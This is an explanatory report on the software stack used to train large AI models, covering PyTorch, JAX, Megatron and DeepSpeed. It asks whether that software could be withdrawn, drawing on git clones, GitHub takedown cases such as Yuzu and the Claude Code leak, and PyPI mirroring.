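# Mirrors, forks and archives of open-source machine learning software, and whether that software could be withdrawn

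## What software trains a large AI model, and who controls it?

Open-source machine learning software is code for building and training neural networks that its owners publish for anyone to copy, change and pass on. Students use it for coursework, and companies use it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Because copying is easy and the licences allow it, there are also copies outside the official repositories, under other people's accounts at code-hosting sites, on servers that distribute software packages, in public archives and on private disks. Some proposals in AI governance would limit the development of advanced AI by law or by treaty. The makers of such a restraint regime would have to decide what to do about the software that already exists, and find out whether they could withdraw it. That depends first on which software a large training run needs, which parts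 of it are public, and who maintains them.

### One training step, from the script to the chip

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and computes a single number, the error, that measures how wrong the predictions were. It then calculates the gradients, which are the rates at which the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Finally, a rule called the optimiser uses the gradients to shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) ran 300,000 such steps to train a GPT-2-type model.

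The software stack is all the software that a training run needs, from the developer's own program down to the code inside the chip. The training script sits at the top of the stack. It is usually a fairly short Python program in which the developer sets the shape of the model, the data, the batch size and the number of steps. AI companies rarely publish the scripts behind their leading models, but working examples are easy to find. For instance, the repository (a project's source code and the recorded history of its changes) for NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* includes ready-made scripts.

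The script calls a framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, which is general software for defining and training neural networks. The framework performs arithmetic on large arrays of numbers (tensor operations) and computes gradients by automatic differentiation. It records every operation that leads from the weights to the error and has a formula for the derivative of each. It then multiplies those derivatives together by the chain rule, working backwards from the error, until every weight has its gradient. According to its developers, JAX can differentiate through loops, branches and recursion, and can take derivatives of derivatives. The source code of both frameworks is public.

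A framework is enough to train a small model, but for a large one the developer adds a training library, which runs on top of the framework and spreads one training run over many chips. Two of the most important training libraries are Megatron, from the chip maker NVIDIA, and DeepSpeed, which began at Microsoft. Their source code is also public.

A compiler below the framework turns tensor operations into kernels, small programs that run on the chip, which is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). JAX relies on the XLA compiler. PyTorch can produce kernels through Triton, a language and compiler that OpenAI released to let programmers write GPU code in something close to Python. XLA and Triton are both public.

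Below the compiler, only some of the software has published source code. The framework uses libraries from the chip's maker for the heaviest routine work. On NVIDIA hardware these include cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, cuDNN for common neural-network operations, and NCCL for passing data between chips. NVIDIA publishes the source of NCCL but distributes cuBLAS and cuDNN only in compiled form. AMD, its main rival in GPUs, releases its own communication library, RCCL, under an open licence. Below these libraries is the driver, which the operating system uses to send work to the chip. NVIDIA has published the source of the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, but it distributes the rest of the driver and the firmware, the code that runs on the chip's internal controllers, in compiled form.

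So the public part of the stack runs beneath the companies' private scripts and on top of the vendor's closed libraries and firmware. That closed code makes it harder to keep a working copy offline.

The difference between source code and compiled packages matters at every layer of the stack, and "PyTorch is open source" can mislead a reader who misses it. Source code is text that a programmer can read and alter. A compiled package contains machine instructions for particular chips and operating systems, and most users handle only this form. They install a wheel, a ready-to-install Python package, from PyPI, the central registry for Python software, or they download a container image, a file that bundles a program with nearly everything it needs to run. NVIDIA's *Installation* lists three ways to install Megatron Core: from PyPI, in a container, or by building from source. All three also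 require PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit. The licence can differ between source code and compiled packages. NVIDIA's *Governing Terms* for another product, the NeMo Platform, put the source code under the open Apache 2.0 licence and warn that containers and other binaries may carry different terms. Saving a project's source code therefore does not necessarily save the packages that people run.

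### How a model fits onto many chips

Training libraries exist because of memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what a chip must hold when a developer trains with Adam, a widely used optimiser, and stores numbers partly in 16-bit and partly in 32-bit form. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient. The optimiser adds 12 more: 4 for a precise copy of the weight, 4 for a running average of past gradients and 4 for a running measure of their variance. The total is 16 bytes per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters,

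70 × 10⁹ parameters × 16 bytes = 1.12 × 10¹² bytes = 1.12 TB

1.12 TB ÷ 80 GB per chip = 14 chips

Fourteen chips with 80 GB of memory each would be full before processing any text. Training also produces activations, the intermediate results that the framework keeps for the backward pass, and these can take up more memory than everything else. In one of Rajbhandari and colleagues' examples, a model of only 1.5 billion parameters needs 24 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser state and about 60 GB for activations. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them when needed reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by about a third.

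Adding chips does not by itself make a large model fit in memory. The simplest way to use many chips is plain data parallelism, in which every chip holds the complete model and works on its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients. Because each chip must hold the whole model, the 70-billion-parameter model would not fit however many chips were added. In 2019, on chips with 32 GB of memory, this method ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters.

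Megatron splits individual layers across chips. Part of each layer in a transformer, the standard design for language models, multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to every entry of the result, and multiplies again by a matrix B. Shoeybi and colleagues split A into blocks of columns, so that one chip can compute GeLU(XA₁) and another GeLU(XA₂) without waiting for each other. If they had split A by rows, each chip would have held only half of every sum, and because GeLU(a + b) is not GeLU(a) + GeLU(b), the chips would have had to combine their sums before applying GeLU. They then split B by rows. Each chip multiplies its piece by its own part of B, and one addition across all the chips, called an all-reduce, gives the finished output. The attention part of the layer, which relates tokens to one another, splits in the same way because it already consists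 of separate "heads". The whole layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Shoeybi and colleagues split each layer across eight GPUs and ran 64 of these groups in parallel, training a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs at 76% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. They did this by adding a few communication commands to ordinary PyTorch code, without a new compiler.

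ZeRO, the method at the centre of DeepSpeed, keeps the layers whole and removes the duplication. The chips still divide the batch, but they also divide the 16 bytes per parameter, in up to three stages. If N chips divide only the optimiser state, each holds 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter. If they also divide the gradients, each holds 2 + 14/N. If they divide the weights as well, each holds 16/N and must fetch the missing weights from the others just before using them. For the 70-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, these formulas give about 293 GB, 155 GB and 17.5 GB per chip. Only the last fits into 80 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that the first two stages need no more communication than plain data parallelism, and that the third needs about 50% more.

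Developers often combine the two methods. Cutting each layer of the same model eight ways leaves 8.75 billion parameters, or 140 GB, on each chip. If eight such groups then divide the optimiser state among themselves, the memory needed per chip drops to about 48 GB, again with 64 chips in total. The methods have also spread beyond the libraries that introduced them. PyTorch now has its own version of full division, FSDP, and Megatron supports it too, so ZeRO would still be available if DeepSpeed were removed from the internet.

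Most of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which make this problem harder. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 685 billion parameters by the count in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This keeps the computation per token modest, but every expert must still be held in memory. Megatron Core therefore places different experts on different chips and sends the tokens to them. Without optimization, this traffic can take up to 60% of the training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3, and much of NVIDIA's engineering since 2019 has gone into reducing it or running it at the same time as computation.

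### How large a run the public stack can carry

According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a report by NVIDIA's engineers, companies and universities have used the library to train mixture-of-experts models of up to trillions of parameters on clusters of up to thousands of GPUs. The only model family that the report's introduction names as trained this way is NVIDIA's own Nemotron-3. The speeds it gives for DeepSeek-V3 come from NVIDIA running that model's design as a benchmark, so they are not evidence that DeepSeek used Megatron. The largest figures in the repository also come from a benchmark. NVIDIA reports running a 462-billion-parameter model on 6,144 of its H100 chips at a little under half of their theoretical peak, but it did not train the model to completion. Such a benchmark shows that the software can keep thousands of chips busy, which is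 the hard part of the library's job, but not that it could sustain a training run of several months.

*Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) provides evidence from outside the company. It describes work by the EUROPA consortium, made up of the firm Domyn and two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The consortium used TorchTitan, a public training library from the PyTorch project, on JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich that hundreds of scientific projects share. Its test model had 952 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token, and one copy occupied 384 GPUs. Each GPU processed 90 tokens per second at first, and about 1,300 after the consortium reorganised the communication between chips and moved stored activations into the memory of the neighbouring processors.

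That is a scaling experiment and not a finished model. At 1,300 tokens per second on each of 384 GPUs, one copy of the model would need about 232 days and roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations) to train on ten trillion tokens. Running more copies in parallel would shorten the time. The software no longer looks like the limit. The fourteen-fold gain took skilled people as well as access to the code, since the consortium already had the same public libraries as everyone else when it managed 90 tokens per second. Those people then contributed changes back to TorchTitan and PyTorch, where others can use them.

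The leading companies disclose less, but what they have published suggests that they combine public software with private code. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, lists PyTorch and Triton as its training software and reports that training took 2.1 million H100-hours. Google's model cards for Gemini list JAX and Pathways, an in-house system for coordinating chips. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3 with its own framework, HAI-LLM. In 2025 it published DeepEP, which handles the traffic between experts, and NVIDIA has since built it into Megatron Core. NVIDIA developed Megatron itself partly in private until December 2025, when it moved day-to-day development to GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Nobody outside these companies can measure how much faster their private code runs, but the public libraries are good enough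 that a group without private code could attempt a model of nearly a trillion parameters.

### Who looks after the code

Each project has a steward, an organisation or team that controls the official repository and decides what goes into new releases. PyTorch began at Meta in 2016. In September 2022, Meta handed it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects (Linux Foundation, 2022). The founding members were AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA. DeepSpeed, which Microsoft contributed, joined in May 2025, when the foundation took on projects besides PyTorch (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). The foundation now governs and administers DeepSpeed, and still listed it among its projects in November 2026, when it published Simpson's account of the work on JUPITER.

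Control of JAX is less clear. JAX's *About the project* describes it as a research project and "not an official Google product", led by a core team with frequent contributions from Google DeepMind, the rest of Alphabet and NVIDIA. But Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, listed Google as the repository's owner in 2024, and Google is the closest thing JAX has to a corporate steward. The same index put the whole repository at only 79 MB.

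| Project | Type | Steward | Licence | Legal seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Framework | PyTorch Foundation (Linux Foundation) | BSD type | United States |
| JAX | Framework | JAX core team, with Google | Apache 2.0 | United States |
| Megatron | Training library | NVIDIA | BSD type, with some Apache parts | United States |
| DeepSpeed | Training library | PyTorch Foundation (Linux Foundation) | Apache 2.0 | United States |

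BSD and Apache are permissive licences, which let anyone copy, modify and redistribute the code, including for profit, as long as the copyright notices stay in place. Whether an owner could revoke that permission is a separate legal question. The package data for NVIDIA's *megatron-core 0.20.1* (2026) list its licence as BSD. According to an older NVIDIA licence file, some files came from Google, Facebook and Hugging Face, partly under Apache terms. Megatron code has also been reused outside NVIDIA. When the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen-7B, one of its early language models, it included NVIDIA's copyright notice for Megatron code.

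All four projects answer to organisations in one country, so a single government could put pressure on every steward. But no steward can turn off copies already in use, and developers in China can run DeepSpeed on Chinese hardware because it supports Huawei's Ascend processors as well as chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

NVIDIA controls several parts of the stack, including Megatron, the closed libraries and the driver. In December 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps to run supercomputers. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reported that on 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced it would also buy Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, datasets and code. NVIDIA counts more than 18 million users and 3 million models there, and promises that the platform will stay open and that nobody will need NVIDIA chips to use it. NDTV's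 *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and that officials at the US Department of Justice have asked whether it would give the company control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. None of the four projects in the table relies on Hugging Face for its official repository, so the purchase would matter more for models and for the many smaller pieces of software that developers download from the platform.

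NVIDIA's rivals are making PyTorch less dependent on NVIDIA chips. Google has open-sourced TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch programs on Google's own processors, and Amazon has introduced a similar tool for its Trainium chips, according to UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips*, which is based on a TechCrunch story. If these tools work as well as the companies hope, a developer who lost access to NVIDIA's closed libraries could switch to another vendor's hardware and keep most of their code.

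### Three meanings of "withdrawn"

Withdrawing open-source software can mean that its steward deletes the repository, but it can also mean much more, and people who argue about whether the software can be withdrawn may be thinking of different events.

Unpublishing software means removing it only from its official hosts. NVIDIA could unpublish Megatron without anyone's consent by deleting its GitHub repository and PyPI packages. This would not remove the Megatron code in Alibaba's old release.

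Suppression is the removal of all copies that the public can reach. For Megatron, that would include every public fork (a copy of the repository under another owner, who can develop it separately), every mirror (a server that keeps a synchronised copy) and every public archive. NVIDIA has no authority over the owners of most of these, many of whom are outside the United States. Private copies inside companies, universities and government laboratories would remain.

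Software is lost when nobody who wants it can obtain, run or rebuild it. A single working private copy prevents loss if its holder is willing to use it. So does a programmer who can rewrite the software, and Shoeybi and colleagues' 2019 paper contains the equations for splitting a layer and several lines of the code.

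## What happens to the copies when a code repository is deleted or taken down?

The official repositories of PyTorch, JAX, Megatron and DeepSpeed are on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. If a project's steward deletes its repository, or GitHub blocks it, the page goes offline at once, but anyone who had already copied the code still has it. How complete those copies are, and whether a stranger can trust them, depends on git, the program that nearly all software projects use to record changes.

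### What a clone contains

A developer who wants the code runs "git clone", which downloads the repository to their own machine. By default, the download includes every recorded version of every file, along with the author and date of each change. The repository on GitHub is official only because the steward publishes there, and any full clone could replace it on another server.

Git names every piece of data by its hash, a short string of fixed length computed from the data. Even the smallest change to the data produces a completely different hash. With SHA-1, git's usual hash function, the hash has 40 characters, and a file containing only the word "hello" and a line break gets a name beginning with ce01362 on every computer. For each folder, git stores a list of the files with their hashes, then hashes the list. Each saved version of the project, called a commit, contains the hash of the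 top folder, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message, and git hashes the commit too. Changing one character in a file from 2019 would change the hashes of the file, its folder, the commit and every commit after it, so the hash of the latest commit identifies the whole history.

An engineer can check a clone of Megatron from a stranger by comparing one hash. Git recomputes the hashes when it downloads a repository, and the command "git fsck" does the same for a copy that arrives on a disk. If the hash of the latest commit matches one known from before the deletion, the code is what NVIDIA published. Known hashes are easy to find, because developers write them into the build files of other programs, and archives such as Software Heritage use them to index code.

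In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI demonstrated a weakness in SHA-1 by producing two different files with the same hash, but they constructed both files for the purpose. Finding a substitute for a file that somebody else has already published is far harder, and nobody has publicly done it for SHA-1. The more practical limit is that a matching hash shows only that old code is unaltered. It does not help anyone judge the changes that a stranger has added since.

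A clone also leaves out much of what surrounds the code. GitHub stores bug reports (which it calls issues), code reviews and discussions in its own database, and it keeps the ready-built files that developers attach to a release on its servers outside git. Some projects keep very large files outside git with an extension called Git LFS, and a developer who clones without the extension gets only a short text file with the hash and size of each one. PyTorch's repository refers to dozens of other projects as submodules. The clone records which commit of each project PyTorch needs, but it downloads their files only if the developer adds an option to the command. JAX's build script fetches the source of the XLA compiler from a separate repository, so somebody who saved only JAX's repository could not build all of it offline. Losing the issues might do more harm than it seems, because engineers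 use them to record which versions of the driver, the compiler and the libraries crash together.

### Forks on GitHub

GitHub keeps forks on its own servers and calls a project, its forks and the forks of those forks a repository network. The *Forks* page of GitHub's documentation says that the repositories in a public network share their git data. A commit that a user pushes to one fork can therefore be reachable through the others, even after the user deletes that fork.

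Deleting a public GitHub repository does not delete its forks. An active public fork becomes the new parent of the network, and the other public forks stay online. This is what would happen if NVIDIA deleted the Megatron repository. If the owner makes the repository private instead, the public forks stay public in a separate network. GitHub deletes a repository's forks along with it only when the repository is private, and even then it cannot delete clones on people's own machines.

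GitHub counts tens of thousands of forks of PyTorch and thousands each of JAX, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. GitHub hosts all of these forks and can block them together, so they are not independent copies. Many are also out of date, because developers often fork a project to propose a single change and never update the fork afterwards. The counts exclude clones on laptops, university clusters and rival hosts. Developers usually clone a fork before editing it, so a large number of forks is indirect evidence of many private copies, though nobody knows how many developers have kept theirs.

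### How one notice can disable thousands of repositories

The usual tool for removing code from GitHub is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that protects a hosting company from liability for its users' copyright infringements as long as the company follows a set procedure. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a copyright owner first confirms that the code is theirs and that the user had no permission to publish it, and then sends GitHub a notice under penalty of perjury. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but leaves the two parties to settle whether the claim is valid. If the complaint concerns only some files, the user gets about one business day to remove them. If it concerns the whole repository, GitHub disables the repository without that delay. The user can reply with a counter notice, and GitHub then restores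 the code unless the owner shows within 10 to 14 days that they have gone to court.

GitHub used to take down forks automatically with their parent. In 2014, it announced in *A Better DMCA Process* that copyright owners would have to investigate and name each fork, and that it would split the network to keep the other forks up. However, GitHub acts against every fork in the network at the time if the owner has named all the existing forks of a fully infringing repository and users are still making new ones. It may also disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the owner swears that, judging by a representative number of forks, all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the parent. All four machine learning projects have networks well above that size.

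The DMCA also forbids tools that circumvent technical locks, such as encryption, on copyrighted works. A copyright owner can use this rule against code that somebody else wrote, and the law provides no counter notice for such claims. GitHub handles them differently from other complaints. It has lawyers and engineers review each claim, invites the repository's owner to respond, and leaves the code online if it cannot tell whether the claim is valid.

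### youtube-dl and Yuzu

In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, made a circumvention claim against youtube-dl, an open-source program for downloading videos. GitHub took down the main repository and several others. Within about a week there were hundreds of new forks on GitHub and its competitor GitLab (The Next Web, 2020). Someone also attached the source code to the repository where GitHub publishes its takedown notices, by exploiting the way forks share data with their parent. GitHub restored youtube-dl a few weeks after the takedown, in November, because it had concluded that the program did not break the law. The repository was still there when TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* appeared in 2026, although similar complaints had taken down the project's website.

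Nintendo had a much stronger position against Yuzu, a program that runs games for its Switch console on ordinary computers. It sued the developers on 26 February 2024, and they settled a week later for $2.4 million, stopped work and handed over the code. On 29 April Nintendo sent GitHub a single takedown notice, and within days GitHub had disabled a network of 8,535 repositories. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo DMCA Notice Wipes Out 8,535 Yuzu Repos, Mig Switch Also Targeted* called it perhaps the most efficient takedown on the internet in recent years. But the code remained online in many other places, according to PC Gamer's *Nintendo keeps playing DMCA whack-a-mole with Yuzu Switch emulator copies on Github*, and one successor, Sudachi, was still on GitHub. Sudachi's developer had removed some of the code for handling encryption keys.

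Nintendo has kept pursuing the remaining copies. In July 2024 it listed 14 repositories of Yuzu's successors, including Sudachi, for removal. The developer of a rival program, Ryujinx, gave it up that autumn after Nintendo offered him an agreement, although PC Gamer had thought Ryujinx was in a stronger legal position. In February 2025 Nintendo named nine Ryujinx repositories in one notice, and GitHub disabled 4,238, according to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Easily Kills 4,238 Switch Emu Repos on Yuzu Lawsuit Anniversary* (2025). Nintendo sent seven more notices on a single day in August 2026. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Wipes Out 400+ Switch Emulator Repos in Single-Day GitHub Sweep* pointed out that every program they listed was already supposed to be gone. Notebookcheck's *Nintendo targeted 401 Switch emulator repositories through GitHub's fork-network rule* counted 401 repositories, including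 311 from a Yuzu successor called Suyu and 29 from Skyline, whose developers had abandoned it in 2023.

Some projects have left GitHub. After an earlier wave of notices in 2026, PC Gamer's *They can never kill emulation* found that repositories on developers' own servers were still up. Ryubing, a continuation of Ryujinx, moved elsewhere after a notice, according to Read Only Memo's *So Nintendo's really gonna just keep on DMCAing Switch emulator forks, huh*. More than two years of pressure from a rich and determined company ended both of the leading projects and drove their successors off GitHub, where most programmers work, but it did not get rid of the code.

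### VibeVoice

Microsoft's removal of VibeVoice-TTS is the closest precedent for withdrawing a training library, because Microsoft withdrew its own machine learning code after publishing it under an open licence. VibeVoice-TTS generates up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, Microsoft announced in the repository for *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

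The repository was offline by 4 September, less than two weeks after the code became public, and volunteers put up a backup on GitHub the same day. They later added tools for adapting the model to new voices and languages, so development of the withdrawn code continued without Microsoft. Somebody also uploaded the largest version of the model to Hugging Face on 4 September, according to the description of *vibevoice-models*, a collection there that links to the upload. Microsoft resumed publishing, releasing a smaller speech generator in December and a speech recogniser in January 2026.

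Microsoft owns both GitHub and VibeVoice, so it could have removed the volunteers' copy from the site without asking another company. It apparently chose not to. The MIT licence lets anyone redistribute the work, so a copyright complaint would have been hard to justify. The case therefore shows how little a company achieves by deleting only its own repository. It is weaker evidence about what Microsoft could have achieved by trying to suppress the code.

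### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code, a program in which the AI company Anthropic's Claude models write and edit software, is not open source, but Anthropic accidentally published its source code on 31 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Version 2.1.88, distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, included a source map of about 60 MB. Programmers use source maps to trace compiled code back to the original source when debugging, and this one let anyone reconstruct about 512,000 lines. The code was on GitHub within hours.

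Anthropic withdrew the package and sent GitHub a takedown notice on the same day. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, following the Wall Street Journal, describes them as copies and adaptations of the leaked code. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* instead gives 8,100 as the number of separate takedown requests.

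GitHub's own note on the published notice, which Ars Technica quotes, supports neither version. Anthropic had named one repository and nearly 100 forks in its complaint, and alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the parent. GitHub applied its rule for large networks and disabled the whole network. That network evidently included forks of a different repository, which contains Anthropic's published examples and documentation for Claude Code and no leaked source. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a "skill", a set of instructions for the program. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said that this was unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix it.

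Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. According to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, the correction came within hours. Those 97 repositories were about 1.2% of the ones GitHub had disabled. Some of the others may have held leaked code that Anthropic had not identified, so 97 is not a count of all the copies. But the 8,100 figure mostly measures the size of the network, and the same caution applies to the large numbers in the Nintendo cases.

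The takedown made the original files harder to find, according to PiunikaWeb, but copies survived elsewhere. Ars Technica linked to an archived version of the main leaked repository after the takedown and described Anthropic's task as an "extreme uphill battle". *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on a personal blog, also mentions copies on decentralised platforms, where no company can act on a takedown notice. The claim is plausible, but the source is weak.

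The leak also led to a rewrite called claw-code. The Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rebuild the core of the TypeScript program in Python overnight. The aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot quotes. Users bookmarked the repository about 100,000 times, and it was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April. The project's developers say it contains none of Anthropic's code, but Jenkins notes that no court has tested this and that the rewrite may count as a derivative work.

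In claw-code, Jin was rewriting a program whose source had just become public, so the project does not show that AI can rebuild a missing program overnight from papers and memory.

### How much the cases prove

In 2025, GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices that affected 47,228 repositories, an average of about 18 per notice. The average is misleading because nearly half of the repositories were affected in August and November. TorrentFreak suspects that a few bulk complaints against projects with many forks caused those spikes. The number of affected repositories rose by about half from 2024, but it is still a small fraction of the hundreds of millions that GitHub hosts. Takedowns work well on a single host, because one email can do in a few days what would otherwise take thousands of separate requests.

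Takedowns also make further development harder. The developers of youtube-dl have to keep up with changes at YouTube, and The Next Web pointed out in 2020 that users would struggle to know which of the many new forks to follow. TorrentFreak noted that few people have the skills to write a program like Yuzu, so its developers cannot easily stay anonymous. Training libraries have similar problems, since their few maintainers must adapt them to each new generation of chips. Users also have to work out which copies to trust. PiunikaWeb reported on suspicious npm packages that appeared to target programmers trying to compile the leaked Claude Code. A user with a known hash can tell a genuine old version from a tampered one, but somebody has to read the code of a new version from an unfamiliar maintainer.

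In all four cases at least some of the code survived in public, but these cases are not a fair sample and don't show that published code cannot be suppressed. Journalists write about takedowns that affect thousands of repositories or fail in an amusing way. When a takedown succeeds completely, there is no surviving copy to write about. In March 2025, Anthropic sent a notice against a repository that users were still forking. Anthropic named all the forks it knew of, and GitHub (2025) disabled the whole network, which had only 15 repositories. That takedown drew much less attention than the one a year later. The code may have survived in private clones, or it may be gone from public view. Most of the other notices GitHub receives leave the same uncertainty, so nobody can calculate from the famous cases how often suppression fails.

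I expect PyTorch to behave like the famous cases, because it has even more forks than Yuzu had and many more people depend on it for their work. The bias is a bigger concern for the small packages needed to build a framework. Some have one maintainer and a handful of forks, and a takedown of one of those could succeed without anybody noticing until a build failed.

Comparisons with Yuzu and Claude Code also need care because people who kept that code took a legal risk. Nintendo argued that distributing Yuzu at all was illegal, and Anthropic had never given anyone permission to copy Claude Code's source. That risk gave many of them a reason to delete their copies or keep quiet. The permissive licences of PyTorch and Megatron let companies and universities keep their copies openly and move them to a new host.

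The licence also makes it harder to use the DMCA against the Megatron forks. NVIDIA would have to state under penalty of perjury that their owners had no permission to publish them, although its own licence gives that permission. Any owner could send a counter notice, and GitHub would restore the fork unless NVIDIA went to court within 10 to 14 days. GitHub could still remove the forks from its servers, by choice or under a government order, but clones on other people's machines would remain.

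## How do package mirrors keep software installable, and where do they fail?

The clones that survive a takedown hold source code, but most users install PyTorch as a wheel, a prebuilt package, by typing "pip install torch". If PyPI shut down, that command would fail until someone pointed pip, Python's standard installer, to another server with the same wheels. Many organisations already keep such servers as mirrors of PyPI.

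### From a command to a working installation

To install torch, pip first requests the project's page in PyPI's Simple index. The page lists every file the project offers, with a download address and a hash for each. Pip uses a wheel's file name to check whether it suits the user's machine. In torch-2.8.0-cp312-cp312-manylinux_2_28_x86_64.whl, 2.8.0 is the version, cp312 means Python 3.12, and the rest means a fairly recent Linux system on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor. Pip ignores files that do not fit and normally takes the newest version among the rest. If it finds no suitable wheel, it downloads the source code and tries to build the package, which may require a compiler and further packages.

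Pip downloads the wheel itself from a second server, files.pythonhosted.org. *Admin on Apache Org Exposed for 2.5 Years via Deleted PyPI Package* (Marshall, 2026) traces both steps in pip's log. Pip computes the hash of the downloaded file and stops if it differs from the one in the index. It then reads the wheel's list of dependencies, the other packages that PyTorch needs, and repeats these steps for each one.

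On a machine with NVIDIA chips, PyTorch's dependencies include Triton and NVIDIA's cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL libraries, which NVIDIA publishes on PyPI in compiled form. A copy of PyPI therefore contains closed libraries that are missing from a clone of PyTorch's repository, but it does not contain NVIDIA's driver. It also lacks PyTorch's nightly builds and many of its builds for AMD chips and particular versions of CUDA, which PyTorch keeps on its own server.

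Copying only PyTorch and its dependencies is hard because PyPI has no complete record of which packages depend on which. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) states that many source packages determine their dependencies by running a script during installation, so PyPI would have to run strangers' code to identify them. The practical method is to install PyTorch and save whatever pip downloads.

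### Full mirrors and caches

The standard program for copying all of PyPI is bandersnatch. PyPI gives every project a serial number that rises whenever the project changes. According to its documentation, bandersnatch first fetches the list of serial numbers. For each project that has changed since the last run, it then fetches the hashes and file addresses, downloads the files it lacks and writes a new index page in PyPI's format. The operator repeats this on a timer. An old README suggests every two minutes, although in practice a mirror can be up to an hour behind PyPI.

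A bandersnatch mirror is a folder of ordinary files that any web server can deliver. It has no search function and accepts no uploads, but pip needs neither, and a user can switch to the mirror by changing one setting. If PyPI disappeared, a full mirror would stop receiving updates but keep serving the files it had. Its operator could still check those files against the saved hashes with bandersnatch's "verify" command.

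A caching proxy is much cheaper than a full mirror. It sits between an organisation's computers and PyPI, fetches a file the first time somebody requests it, and keeps a copy for later requests. velodex's *From bandersnatch*, a guide from the makers of one such proxy, says that the set of packages most mirrors exist to serve is thousands of times smaller than PyPI. It also warns that the cache holds nothing until somebody requests it or the operator loads it in advance. If PyPI vanished, a company's cache would probably hold the PyTorch release its engineers installed last month, but not an older one they needed to reproduce an experiment.

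### The size of PyPI

Published figures for PyPI's size look inconsistent because they count different things. In May, Hopper (2026) reported in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* that PyPI had about 36 TB of live files, meaning those that pip can still find through the index. The velodex guide gives 41.8 TB. In August, PyPI (2026) said in *How AWS Powers PyPI and the PSF* that it stored about 100 TB of package archives with Amazon. Much of the gap is deleted releases and abandoned uploads, which Hopper put at another 36 TB in cold storage. Adding these to the live files gives 72 to 78 TB. Growth between May and August may explain some of the remainder, but PyPI has not published a breakdown.

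A full mirror needs only the live files, which total 41.8 TB. They would fit on two large hard disks, and a steady gigabit-per-second connection could download them in about four days. Any university or medium-sized company could afford that. Keeping up with PyPI's growth costs more. In February 2017, the full mirror that Stanley's team kept for an automated testing system measured 488 GiB, or about 0.52 TB (Stanley, 2017, *Indexing modules in Python distributions*). The live files are now roughly eighty times as large, and have doubled since May 2024, when PyPI's statistics page gave a total of 21.0 TB.

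AI packages caused much of that growth. The same statistics page listed 426.5 GB for the nightly builds of Google's TensorFlow framework alone, more than four fifths of the space all of PyPI needed in 2017. The nine largest TensorFlow packages on the list took up about 2.2 TB, a tenth of the registry. PyTorch's main package took up only 155.5 GB, partly because the project keeps its nightly builds elsewhere.

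OpenDev, the team that runs the infrastructure for OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project, gave up its full mirror for this reason. An OpenDev member recalled, in a forum discussion of *PEP 833*, a proposal about PyPI's index format, that AI projects had begun uploading enormous nightly builds and that the mirror grew by "an order of magnitude or more" in a few months. OpenDev now uses an ordinary web server as a caching proxy. Operators who keep a mirror can use bandersnatch's filters to leave out projects above a chosen size or keep only the latest releases. The size filter would tend to exclude the big AI frameworks first, so a mirror that looks complete may lack the packages most important for training.

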